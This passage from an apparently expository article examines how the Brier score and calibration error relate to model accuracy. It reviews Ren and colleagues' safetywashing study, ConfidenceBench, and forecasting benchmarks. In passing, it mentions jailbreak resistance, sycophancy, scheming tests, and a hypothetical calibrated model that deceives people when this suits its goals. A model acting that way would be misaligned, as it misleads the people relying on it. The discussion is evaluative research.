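| 3 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The Brier score ranks these five models almost as accuracy does, because the variance of its refinement term is about 13 times that of its calibration term. The rank correlation between higher accuracy and a better Brier score is 0.9, and only models 1 and 2 are out of order. Accuracy and calibration are unrelated here, with a rank correlation of exactly 0. Model 2 has the best calibration but the worst Brier score, and model 4 has the worst calibration but the second-best Brier score.

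The result changes if the calibration terms vary more. If each were four times as large, the Brier scores would be 0.34, 0.26, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.15, and the rank correlation with accuracy would drop to 0.6. Model 2 would move from last place to second.

Squaring makes the first situation common. Hoessly points out that misstating a probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, while a change in the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07 even if the forecast is perfect. The arch is symmetric, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% also adds 0.07. Among good models, moderate errors in confidence therefore affect the score much less than differences in accuracy do. Large errors have more effect, since confidence that is 40 points too high adds 0.16.

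Damani and colleagues measured a large difference in Brier score that was due mainly to calibration and could not be explained by accuracy. When they also rewarded their model for accurate confidence, its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% without that reward), so the ceiling on refinement hardly changed. Its Brier score was 0.21 instead of 0.37, and its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37.

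When researchers compare several ways of assigning confidence to the same answers, accuracy cannot explain differences in Brier score, because the uncertainty term is the same for every method. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models assess their own work, leaves the term out of such comparisons for this reason. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) attributes the differences in its Brier scores almost entirely to calibration and resolution. One group of methods in that paper had high resolution but large calibration terms, which accounted for their Brier scores.

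Ren and colleagues object to using the Brier score to compare calibration across models, but they accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. That holds if the techniques only rescale the model's confidence and keep different confidence levels distinct, because resolution then stays the same. A technique that uses new information, such as a probe of the model's internal activations, can change resolution as well as calibration.

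### Refinement is not accuracy

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. Refinement measures how uncertain it remains whether an answer is correct once we know the model's confidence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the general form of this term residual uncertainty. Ren and colleagues write that the score "entangles accuracy and calibration", which comes close to treating refinement as a measure of accuracy. They are right that refinement is small when a model is highly accurate, but it can be small at any accuracy.

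Suppose a model gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence every time. Its calibration term is 0 because its confidence matches its accuracy, and its refinement term is 0 because its results are completely predictable. It therefore gets a perfect top-label Brier score of 0, the same as a model that is always right and always reports 100% confidence.

A less extreme case comes from the test of stated confidence by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score nearly equalled those of the two best language models, despite a much lower accuracy:

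| | Accuracy | Uncertainty a(1 − a) | Brier score | Uncertainty minus Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.208 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.053 |

The fifth column equals resolution minus the calibration term, so resolution is at least this large. The volunteer's value is about half of the uncertainty. The volunteer answered fewer questions correctly than either model but made up for it, mostly by having a better idea of which answers were right. Calibration probably explains only a small part of the difference, since all three ECEs are below 0.09. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite the top two models as evidence that accuracy and calibration are different qualities, but the comparison shows more directly that accuracy and resolution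 are different.

Hoessly's simulations show the same thing when every forecast is the true probability. In two of them, the event happened half of the time on average. The median Brier score was 0.167 when the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.20 when they were bunched towards the middle. The frequency of the event and the calibration were the same in both simulations. The scores differed because events with a probability near 50% are harder to predict.

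"Discrimination and calibration" therefore better describes what the Brier score combines. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses these terms and reports accuracy separately. Accuracy still affects the top-label score because it determines the uncertainty term, from which resolution is subtracted.

### The reversal below 50% accuracy

The ceiling a(1 − a) is the same at 5% accuracy as at 95%. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence has a top-label Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 at 5% accuracy. If it improves to 50% accuracy and stays calibrated, its score worsens to 0.25. It must then reach 95% accuracy to get back to 0.0475.

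This affects how to read the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875 that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. A perfectly calibrated model with constant confidence scores worse than 0.1875 if its accuracy is between 25% and 75%, and the five models that scored worse had accuracies between 55% and 69%. Failing to beat the baseline therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model is badly calibrated. The score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst of the five, does prove it, because 0.367 is 0.12 above the model's uncertainty term of 0.247, and only the calibration term can raise a score above uncertainty.

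The reversal appears only if the model's confidence is low when its accuracy is low. Overconfident models show the opposite pattern, as in the column for 90% confidence. Both patterns appear in the Brier scores that Xi and colleagues measured for the models' stated confidence and for their probe.

| Question set | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe | Ministral-3-8B: accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe |
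|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.532 | 0.076 | 6.1% | 0.671 | 0.116 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.455 | 0.097 | 20.7% | 0.564 | 0.091 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.416 | 0.177 | 37.0% | 0.490 | 0.188 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.184 | 0.081 | 66.4% | 0.263 | 0.105 |

The models' stated confidence was far too high on the hard questions, and its Brier score improves at every step as accuracy rises. The probe was much better calibrated. For both models, its Brier score is worst on NQ-open, where accuracy is closest to 50%. For Qwen3-14B, its best score is on SimpleQA-Verified, because the model got more than nine in ten answers wrong and the probe gave low probabilities. The probe could hardly tell the few right answers there from the wrong ones, and its resolution was only 0.004, compared with 0.116 on TriviaQA.

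These figures compare sets of questions rather than models, and the sets differ in more than difficulty. Statisticians advise against comparing Brier scores across such different data. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis, which 7% of people in a US health survey had, and of smoking, which 26% reported. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were ten points too high had a better median score, 0.064, although they were clearly worse forecasts.

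Hoessly considers it sound to compare scores on the same data. But using the same questions isn't enough for the top-label score, because each model forecasts whether its own answers are correct. In this respect, comparing the top-label scores of a model with 60% accuracy and one with 90% is like comparing forecasts for two groups of patients.

### Why the multiclass score does not reward wrong answers

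In the multiclass score, the event is which option is correct, and this is the same for every model. Multiplying out the squares for one question gives

Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)² = 1 − 2p* + Σₖ pₖ²,

where p* is the probability that the model put on the correct option. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), which adapts the score to text generation, relies on the same two quantities: the probability of the true outcome and the sum of the squared probabilities. The score is 0 only if p* is 1. With four options, a model that puts no probability on the correct one scores at least 1.33, however it divides the rest.

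Suppose a model can rule out option D but can't tell which of A, B and C is correct, so it gives each of them a probability of one third. If it names D with 0% confidence, its top-label error is 0. If it names A, its expected top-label error is 0.22. Its multiclass error is 0.67 in both cases, because the formula doesn't include which answer it names. To improve the multiclass score, the model has to get better at identifying the correct option.

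Many classifiers always choose the option with the highest probability, so they can't choose one they gave zero probability. With four options, their confidence is never below 25%. Even so, a classifier that gave every option 25% and chose wrongly every time would have a top-label score of 0.0625, which looks excellent. Its multiclass score would be 0.75, the same as if it had given those probabilities and chosen correctly every time.

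The multiclass refinement term has its own ceiling. For a given accuracy, refinement is largest when the correct answers that the model missed are spread evenly over the other K − 1 options. Applying Jensen's inequality again gives

Multiclass refinement ≤ 1 − a² − (1 − a)²/(K − 1).

| Accuracy | Top-label ceiling | Multiclass ceiling with four options |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.697 |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 0.750 |
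| 50% | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.480 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.187 |

This ceiling is highest at an accuracy of 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing, so it falls as accuracy rises for every model that does better than chance. On a four-option test, that includes models between 25% and 50% accuracy, where the top-label ceiling still rises. As accuracy drops below chance, the multiclass ceiling declines slightly but stays far from zero. Ren and colleagues used the multiclass Brier score, so this fits their finding that the score closely follows accuracy.

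The protection requires a probability for every option, but tests of stated confidence often collect only one number. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast events, records only the selected answer and a confidence in it, even for multiple-choice questions. It calls the result a "reduced multiclass scoring rule", but it uses the top-label formula, so a model that selects a wrong option and gives it 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues raise the same problem for training, and pair the Brier term with a separate reward for correct answers.

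## What was found when both scores were compared across many models?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared the two scores across dozens of language and image models. On every dataset they tried, the Brier score ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did. RMS calibration error mostly did not, though this varied between datasets. Among the 15 newer models in ConfidenceBench (2026), however, calibration error followed accuracy closely.

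### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to find out which AI safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable, so they needed a general measure of capability. They collected results for 26 chat models and 27 base models on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, mathematics problems and tests of common sense. Base models have only learned to predict text, while chat models have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

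The researchers rescaled the results on each of the twelve benchmarks to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most across models. This sum, the first principal component, is the capabilities score. If the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The chat models ranged from −7.56 for the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score accounted for 71% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models', because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

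For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the capabilities correlation, the rank correlation across models between the benchmark and the capabilities score. As a rule of thumb, they treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, two of the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other among chat models, and maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a capabilities correlation of 81.2% in chat models, so by this standard it is close to being another capability benchmark.

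### The calibration results

Ren and colleagues correlated each calibration measure with the models' accuracy on the same questions, rather than with the capabilities score. They used MMLU for language models and ImageNet for vision models, and repeated the language tests with PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

The researchers also repeated the comparisons after temperature tuning, which divides a model's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them to probabilities. This makes all the probabilities more extreme or less extreme without changing which answer ranks first. In the table, a positive correlation means that more accurate models had better scores.

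| Models | Questions | Brier score | Brier score, tuned | RMS calibration error | RMS calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | MMLU | 95.5% | 99.9% | 20.1% | −8.2% |
| Chat | PIQA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% | −7.0% |
| Chat | MedQA | 83.4% | 96.7% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Base | MMLU | 98.6% | 98.5% | 2.5% | −35.9% |
| Base | PIQA | 98.1% | 98.6% | 31.9% | −11.1% |
| Base | MedQA | 98.7% | 99.7% | 41.2% | 12.4% |
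| Vision | ImageNet | 98.5% | | 15.2% | |

The main text of the paper gives the number of vision models as 44, but its appendix lists only 27 for the calibration test.

Twelve of the thirteen correlations for the Brier score are above 95%. The exception is 83.4%, for chat models on MedQA, and tuning raised it to 96.7%. This rise is expected because the Brier score splits into calibration and refinement. Tuning shrinks the differences in calibration between models, so refinement has more influence on the ranking.

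Ren and colleagues write that their results did not change significantly with the dataset or with tuning. This fairly describes the Brier score but not RMS calibration error, whose correlations range from −35.9% to 47.9%, with two above the paper's own 40% threshold. Tuning lowered the correlation in all six cases, probably because the less accurate models tended to be more overconfident overall, which is the kind of error tuning corrects.

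Correlations near zero are also imprecise with so few models. If the 26 chat models were independent, the 95% interval around the 20.1% correlation for RMS calibration error would run from about −20% to 55%, while the interval around the Brier score's 95.5% would run from about 90% to 98%. The models are not fully independent, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The data still show clearly that the Brier score follows accuracy more closely than RMS calibration error does, but not that RMS calibration error is unrelated to accuracy.

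### Accuracy on one test and general capability

For vision models, ImageNet accuracy is the study's measure of capability, so the correlation with accuracy is also the capabilities correlation. For language models the two can differ. Ren and colleagues don't report how the calibration measures correlate with the capabilities score, but their other figures set limits on it. MMLU accuracy has a correlation of 83.2% with the capabilities score in chat models and 93.1% in base models. If r is the correlation between a calibration measure and MMLU accuracy, and s is the correlation between MMLU accuracy and the capabilities score, then the correlation between the calibration measure and the capabilities score must lie in the range

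rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

For the Brier score, this gives at least 63% in chat models and at least 86% in base models, so the score must follow general capability as well as MMLU accuracy. For RMS calibration error in base models, the range is −34% to 39%, which just meets the paper's definition of low. In chat models, the kind most people use, the range is −38% to 71%, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether RMS calibration error follows general capability.

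### Base models and chat models

Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models. Their RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average, although the paper doesn't specify whether this increase is relative or in percentage points.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar contrast in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's confidence by asking each question repeatedly and treating answers with the same meaning as the same answer. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but chat models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

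Their explanation is that the training of base models penalizes miscalibration. A base model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time could reduce its training loss by lowering that confidence, and training should produce this easy improvement. It can do so in a weak base model as well as in a strong one, so calibration error doesn't have to fall as accuracy rises. This would fit the correlation of 2.5% that Ren and colleagues found for base models on MMLU, but it doesn't explain the 41.2% on MedQA.

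### Knowing which answers are right

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) examined calibration and discrimination separately in 15 chat models answering multiple-choice questions. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, but more accurate models were much better at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

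In the October 2024 version of the paper, Plaut and colleagues tested 14 models on five datasets, including MMLU, using almost 600,000 prompts. They defined confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 100% means that it separates them perfectly.

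Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with ECE. Since a lower ECE is better, the −0.21 has the same direction and nearly the same size as Ren and colleagues' 20.1% for chat models on MMLU. Plaut and colleagues interpret the −0.21 as no correlation, but with 14 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so a fairly strong correlation remains possible.

Five of the models show how these results relate to the refinement term, which equals uncertainty minus resolution:

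| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty a(1 − a) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.241 | 57.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.220 | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.220 | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.169 | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.116 | 85.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo has less than half the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B because it is right more often. Its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones far better, so resolution probably removes a larger share of that uncertainty. Both effects reduce refinement, which will improve the Brier score as capability increases even if calibration doesn't improve.

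Accuracy and discrimination are imperfectly linked. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 16 points. AUROC differs from resolution because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that is always 90% confident when it is right and 80% confident when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 100% and its refinement is 0, because its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model were right 70% of the time, its Brier score would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.199, all of it from the calibration term, so recalibration could remove the whole error.

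### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model in ConfidenceBench did not have the best Brier score. This is a weak exception to the general pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only by its unrounded score, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.006 for Claude and 0.012 for Gemini. Across all 15 models, the published results give a rank correlation of 0.91 between higher accuracy and a better Brier score, close to Ren and colleagues' figures.

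In the same results, higher accuracy and lower ECE had a rank correlation of 0.81, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.94. ECE was therefore correlated with accuracy almost as strongly as the Brier score was on this benchmark. The models are newer than those in Ren and colleagues' study and stated their confidence in words, so it is hard to know which difference between the studies matters most.

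Clearer exceptions appear among models of similar accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least accurate of the three models but had by far the best Brier score. Its advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro came at least partly from calibration, since its ECE was half as large. Its ECE was only slightly lower than Sonnet 4.5's, so higher resolution probably explains most of the gap between their Brier scores.

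The questions in ConfidenceBench make such differences in resolution more likely. There are 200, all hand-written and divided equally between spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know. One question asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A more capable model can hardly be more accurate than a weak one on such a question, but it can recognise that it is guessing. Most models did so and reported about 25% confidence on questions of this kind. The stronger ones were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. On an ordinary exam, fewer questions are pure guesses for a strong model, and accuracy has more influence on the score.

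### Forecasts of real events

A more serious exception comes from Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and asked for the probability of "yes". The models saw only the question, with no news and no market price. About half of the events were settled on or after 30 June 2025, and the models scored as follows on those:

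| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 |
| Same probability for every question | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 |

The constant forecast in the table always predicts the overall frequency of "yes". The four Claude models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033. Newer versions were no better than older ones. On the questions that both versions answered, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

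Across all periods, 480 of the questions that both Sonnets answered were about events settled after the older model's training data ended but before the newer model's did. Any knowledge of those outcomes would have favoured the newer model, which makes the lack of improvement more striking.

As in rain forecasting, the uncertainty term is the same for every model here, so a model can improve its score only through calibration or resolution. For Opus on the later events, Li and colleagues report a calibration term of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012, and most of the remaining score was uncertainty that the model could not resolve from the question alone.

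The multiclass score on an exam also has the same uncertainty for every model, yet Ren and colleagues found that it follows accuracy closely. The difference is that an exam question already has an answer, which a model that has learned more can identify. The result of next month's match does not exist yet, and the models lacked recent news that would help predict it, so greater capability could do less to raise resolution.

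The narrow range of models also matters, because the four Claude models differ much less in capability than a model with half a billion parameters differs from Mixtral 8x22B. Where the gap was wider, the more capable models scored better, as usual. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.024 better than Qwen2.5 7B, and all four Claude models beat both. The study therefore limits the claim that the Brier score follows capability, since the score may not separate strong models of similar ability, particularly on questions whose answers they could not have learned.

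### Earlier and later findings on calibration error

Researchers disagreed about how accuracy relates to calibration error before anyone tested language models this way. Guo and colleagues (2017) described modern classifiers as overconfident, which suggested that progress in accuracy had made calibration worse. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Ren and colleagues' vision models span both periods, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt V2 (2023). Opposite trends in different generations could partly cancel out, which may be one reason the overall correlation was only 15.2%.

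No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Ren and colleagues' full comparison on newer language models. The closest is by Yang and colleagues, who compared pairs of open models, such as the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, or the same model with and without step-by-step thinking. They used five datasets and three ways of obtaining confidence. When two models differed more in accuracy, the more accurate one tended to have a larger advantage in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). Because this correlation is between differences within pairs, it isn't directly comparable with Ren's or Plaut's, but it suggests a stronger link between accuracy and calibration error than either of them found.

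*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also reports a strong negative correlation between accuracy and ECE in reasoning models, ranging from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. Each coefficient describes how accuracy and calibration vary together within one model, so these results don't show whether more accurate models are better calibrated.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that accuracy and calibration tended to improve together in tests of logical proofs, but with large exceptions. Gemini 3 had the second-best accuracy but an ECE of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3, although it was right only 41% of the time.

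*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.027 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 83.8% of the time with an average confidence of 83.8%. A Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters was nearly as accurate, at 80.6%, but its ECE was 0.157. Additional training aimed at calibration lowered its ECE to 0.141 without reducing accuracy, but this was still about five times Opus's ECE.

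## Why do safety researchers want a calibration measure that does not follow capability?

If a safety score improves whenever developers scale up a model, researchers can't use it to tell whether safety research achieved anything. Developers could then present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they prefer RMS calibration error to the Brier score because they consider it much less open to this misuse.

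### The argument for a separate measure

Calibrated confidence helps users decide when to rely on a model. Suppose checking an answer costs £5 and acting on a wrong one costs £50. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%, which for a calibrated model means whenever its confidence is below 90%. But if answers given with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, a user who follows this rule accepts an expected loss of £15 on each of them to save a £5 check. An automated system that refers doubtful cases to a person has the same problem.

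Benchmarks influence what researchers work on. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes them as the most common response to the risks of AI. According to Ren and colleagues, a popular benchmark implicitly sets developers competing, informs policy and affects where funding goes. A safety benchmark that mainly rewards capability would therefore draw safety researchers into capability work.

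About half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. The table gives some of their capabilities correlations for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives good replies in conversation | 78.7% |
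| GPQA | The model answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats age, gender and racial groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | The model resists computer-generated text designed to make it produce harmful content | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | The model lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

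A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. GPQA is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Ren and colleagues conclude that safety research should aim at properties that researchers can measure separately from capability. They compare AI with ordinary computing, where it is easier to tell a faster system from a more secure one. Safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety progress, doesn't require an intention to deceive. Companies want to look responsible and researchers want grants, but people also tend to regard whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research.

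### Origins in "X-Risk Analysis"

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who both co-wrote the paper, had made the general argument two years earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to studying existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They argued that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, since a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A researcher can raise a safety score with or without making the model generally more capable. They called an unintended gain in general capability a "capabilities externality" and suggested that safety researchers keep it small.

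They applied this to truthfulness, which they divided into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Raising accuracy clearly advances general capability, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. The Brier score does not isolate calibration, because it also depends on accuracy and discrimination.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring how much any new method improves both the safety metric and a standard measure of capability. The training experiment by Damani and colleagues is a good example of what they were looking for, because it greatly reduced ECE with almost no change in accuracy.

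The 2022 guide did not rule out safety metrics that correlate with capability. Its main example was anomaly detection, which means recognizing unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers were generally better at it, but researchers could also improve detection without substantially raising capability. The guide therefore asked researchers to show that their method did more than raise capability. Ren and colleagues went further and asked for a measure that general progress would not raise by itself.

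### Would a rule about comparisons be enough?

Researchers could keep the Brier score but use it only to compare techniques on a single model. Ren and colleagues reject this remedy because similar norms have been weak in the past.

Their first example is corruption robustness, the ability of an image classifier to cope with blur, noise and other image damage. Early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved towards metrics that followed capability more closely. Their other example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ambiguous questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so a model may fall back on stereotypes. For comparison, BBQ's creators included disambiguated questions, which do contain the answer. Performance on the disambiguated questions has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind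 nevertheless reported results on the disambiguated questions as a safety metric.

These examples show that such norms can fail, but not how often. Ren and colleagues mention one field, the detection of inputs unlike the training data, where researchers commonly do hold the model constant. They expect the pressure to break a norm to grow as a metric becomes popular, which is plausible, but they don't measure this. Some of their own recommendations are also norms, such as asking the creators of new safety benchmarks to report capabilities correlations, which nobody is forced to do.

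A stronger reason to build the control into the measure is that many people need to compare different models. A developer wants to know whether its new model is better calibrated than the last one, and a customer may be choosing between two companies' models. A rule that allows comparisons only within one model would not help either of them.

### The Risk Index

Most of the researchers who wrote *Safetywashing* worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. In late 2025 CAIS launched its AI Dashboard, which ranks leading models on capability and safety. The dashboard's Risk Index averages six tests scored from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, published at the launch, CAIS lists miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam as one of the six and calls it a test of overconfidence. However, RMS calibration error, the measure that the exam's creators use, also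 counts underconfidence.

The other five tests at launch covered:

- help with biology questions that could serve harmful purposes;
- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards;
- giving false answers under pressure;
- deception and scheming in text-based stories;
- intentional harm in text adventure games.

With six equally weighted tests, a model that lowers its miscalibration score by 12 points lowers its Risk Index by 2.

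The Center for AI Safety reported that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in both text and vision capabilities but ninth on the Risk Index. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second in both capabilities and had the best Risk Index score, 33.6. So the index didn't simply reproduce the capability rankings. Two models are too few to establish how closely it follows capability in general, and because the index is an average, it doesn't show how much miscalibration contributed.

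### A noisy measure also has a low correlation

A measure that doesn't follow capability is easy to design, because even a random number meets that requirement. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality, and they repeat the warning when they discuss tests of bias.

Noise can also hide a close relationship. Suppose a safety property has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but random error accounts for most of the variation in the scores that are meant to measure it. If the random error is unrelated to capability, then

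observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variance in scores that is not noise).

If a property has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but only 15% of the variance in a benchmark's scores reflects that property, the observed correlation between the scores and capability is 0.9 × √0.15, or about 0.35. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, so the benchmark would look separate from capability even though the property it measures isn't.

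They claim that RMS calibration error has a better signal-to-noise ratio than the Brier score because the Brier score mixes in accuracy, which obscures differences in calibration. This reason doesn't address the random error in estimating RMS calibration error itself.

Other evidence shows that calibration error isn't only noise. Ren and colleagues found it was higher on average in chat models than in base models, and a random number would be unlikely to separate the two groups. Damani and colleagues' experiment is more convincing, because ECE fell when they specifically rewarded accurate confidence. Judging a safety measure requires this kind of evidence that it detects real improvements, as well as a low correlation with capabilities.

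### Correlation or slope?

A correlation also leaves out how much a score improves. This came up when adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong. A commenter called nostalgebraist asked why one of the paper's diagrams used both the correlation and the slope of a benchmark against capability. For an ordinary correlation and a straight regression line,

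slope = correlation × (standard deviation of benchmark scores / standard deviation of capability).

Once the correlation is known, the slope only adds information about how widely the scores vary. nostalgebraist suggested reporting that variation directly or reporting only the slope, since a benchmark is useful for safetywashing if its score rises a lot with capability.

The two criteria can give different results. Suppose scores on benchmark X have a correlation of 0.95 with capability and a standard deviation of 1 point, while scores on benchmark Y have a correlation of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 15 points. If capability rises by one standard deviation, the expected gain is 0.95 points on X and 5.25 points on Y. Only Y passes the 40% test, but a developer who only scales up a model can expect a much larger gain on Y than on X. The gain on Y is less certain, because capability accounts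 for only about 12% of the variance in Y's scores.

Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, replied under his forum name, adamk, that the team had not thought closely about whether slopes were preferable and had used correlations mainly to have one standard figure for every benchmark. He agreed that the variance of scores was the more natural way to make the point. If scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a targeted safety technique will usually stand out, even if the correlation with capability is high. He added that this isn't always true, and that low variance may have causes unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

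The objection applies more strongly to the paper's own figures because they are rank correlations, which ignore the size of differences. The low figure for RMS calibration error in chat models means that more accurate models were only slightly more likely to rank higher on calibration. It doesn't measure how much calibration error a developer could expect to remove by scaling up.

Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that the correlations describe past models. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so a safety score could rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve it. Researchers could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with safety training in the comparison. Khoja agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models and don't show cause and effect. He defended them as a practical starting point for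 identifying which problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques. The separate results for base and chat models partly meet that condition.

### Calibrated models can be dangerous

A perfectly calibrated model could still help someone build a weapon, and it might help more than a poorly calibrated one because it could tell the user which steps were likely to fail. It could also deceive people whenever that suited its goals and report honest probabilities the rest of the time.

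Proponents of separable measures don't claim that calibration makes a model safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish intellectual virtues from moral ones, and note that a knowledgeable and rigorous agent isn't necessarily honest or kind. They list honesty separately from calibration for the same reason. The Risk Index likewise averages miscalibration with tests of deception, misuse and harmful behaviour. In such an average, a model can offset a worse result on jailbreaks with an equally large improvement in calibration, so anyone worried about a particular danger has to look at the separate results.

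Hendrycks and Mazeika also discuss the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. They thought this was not yet the main problem in 2022, when many companies had no credible safety efforts, but they advised the field to be on guard against it.

### Safety properties that improve with capability

A property can improve with capability and still matter. People have good reason to want models that are right more often and whose confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, and a better Brier score can reflect both improvements.

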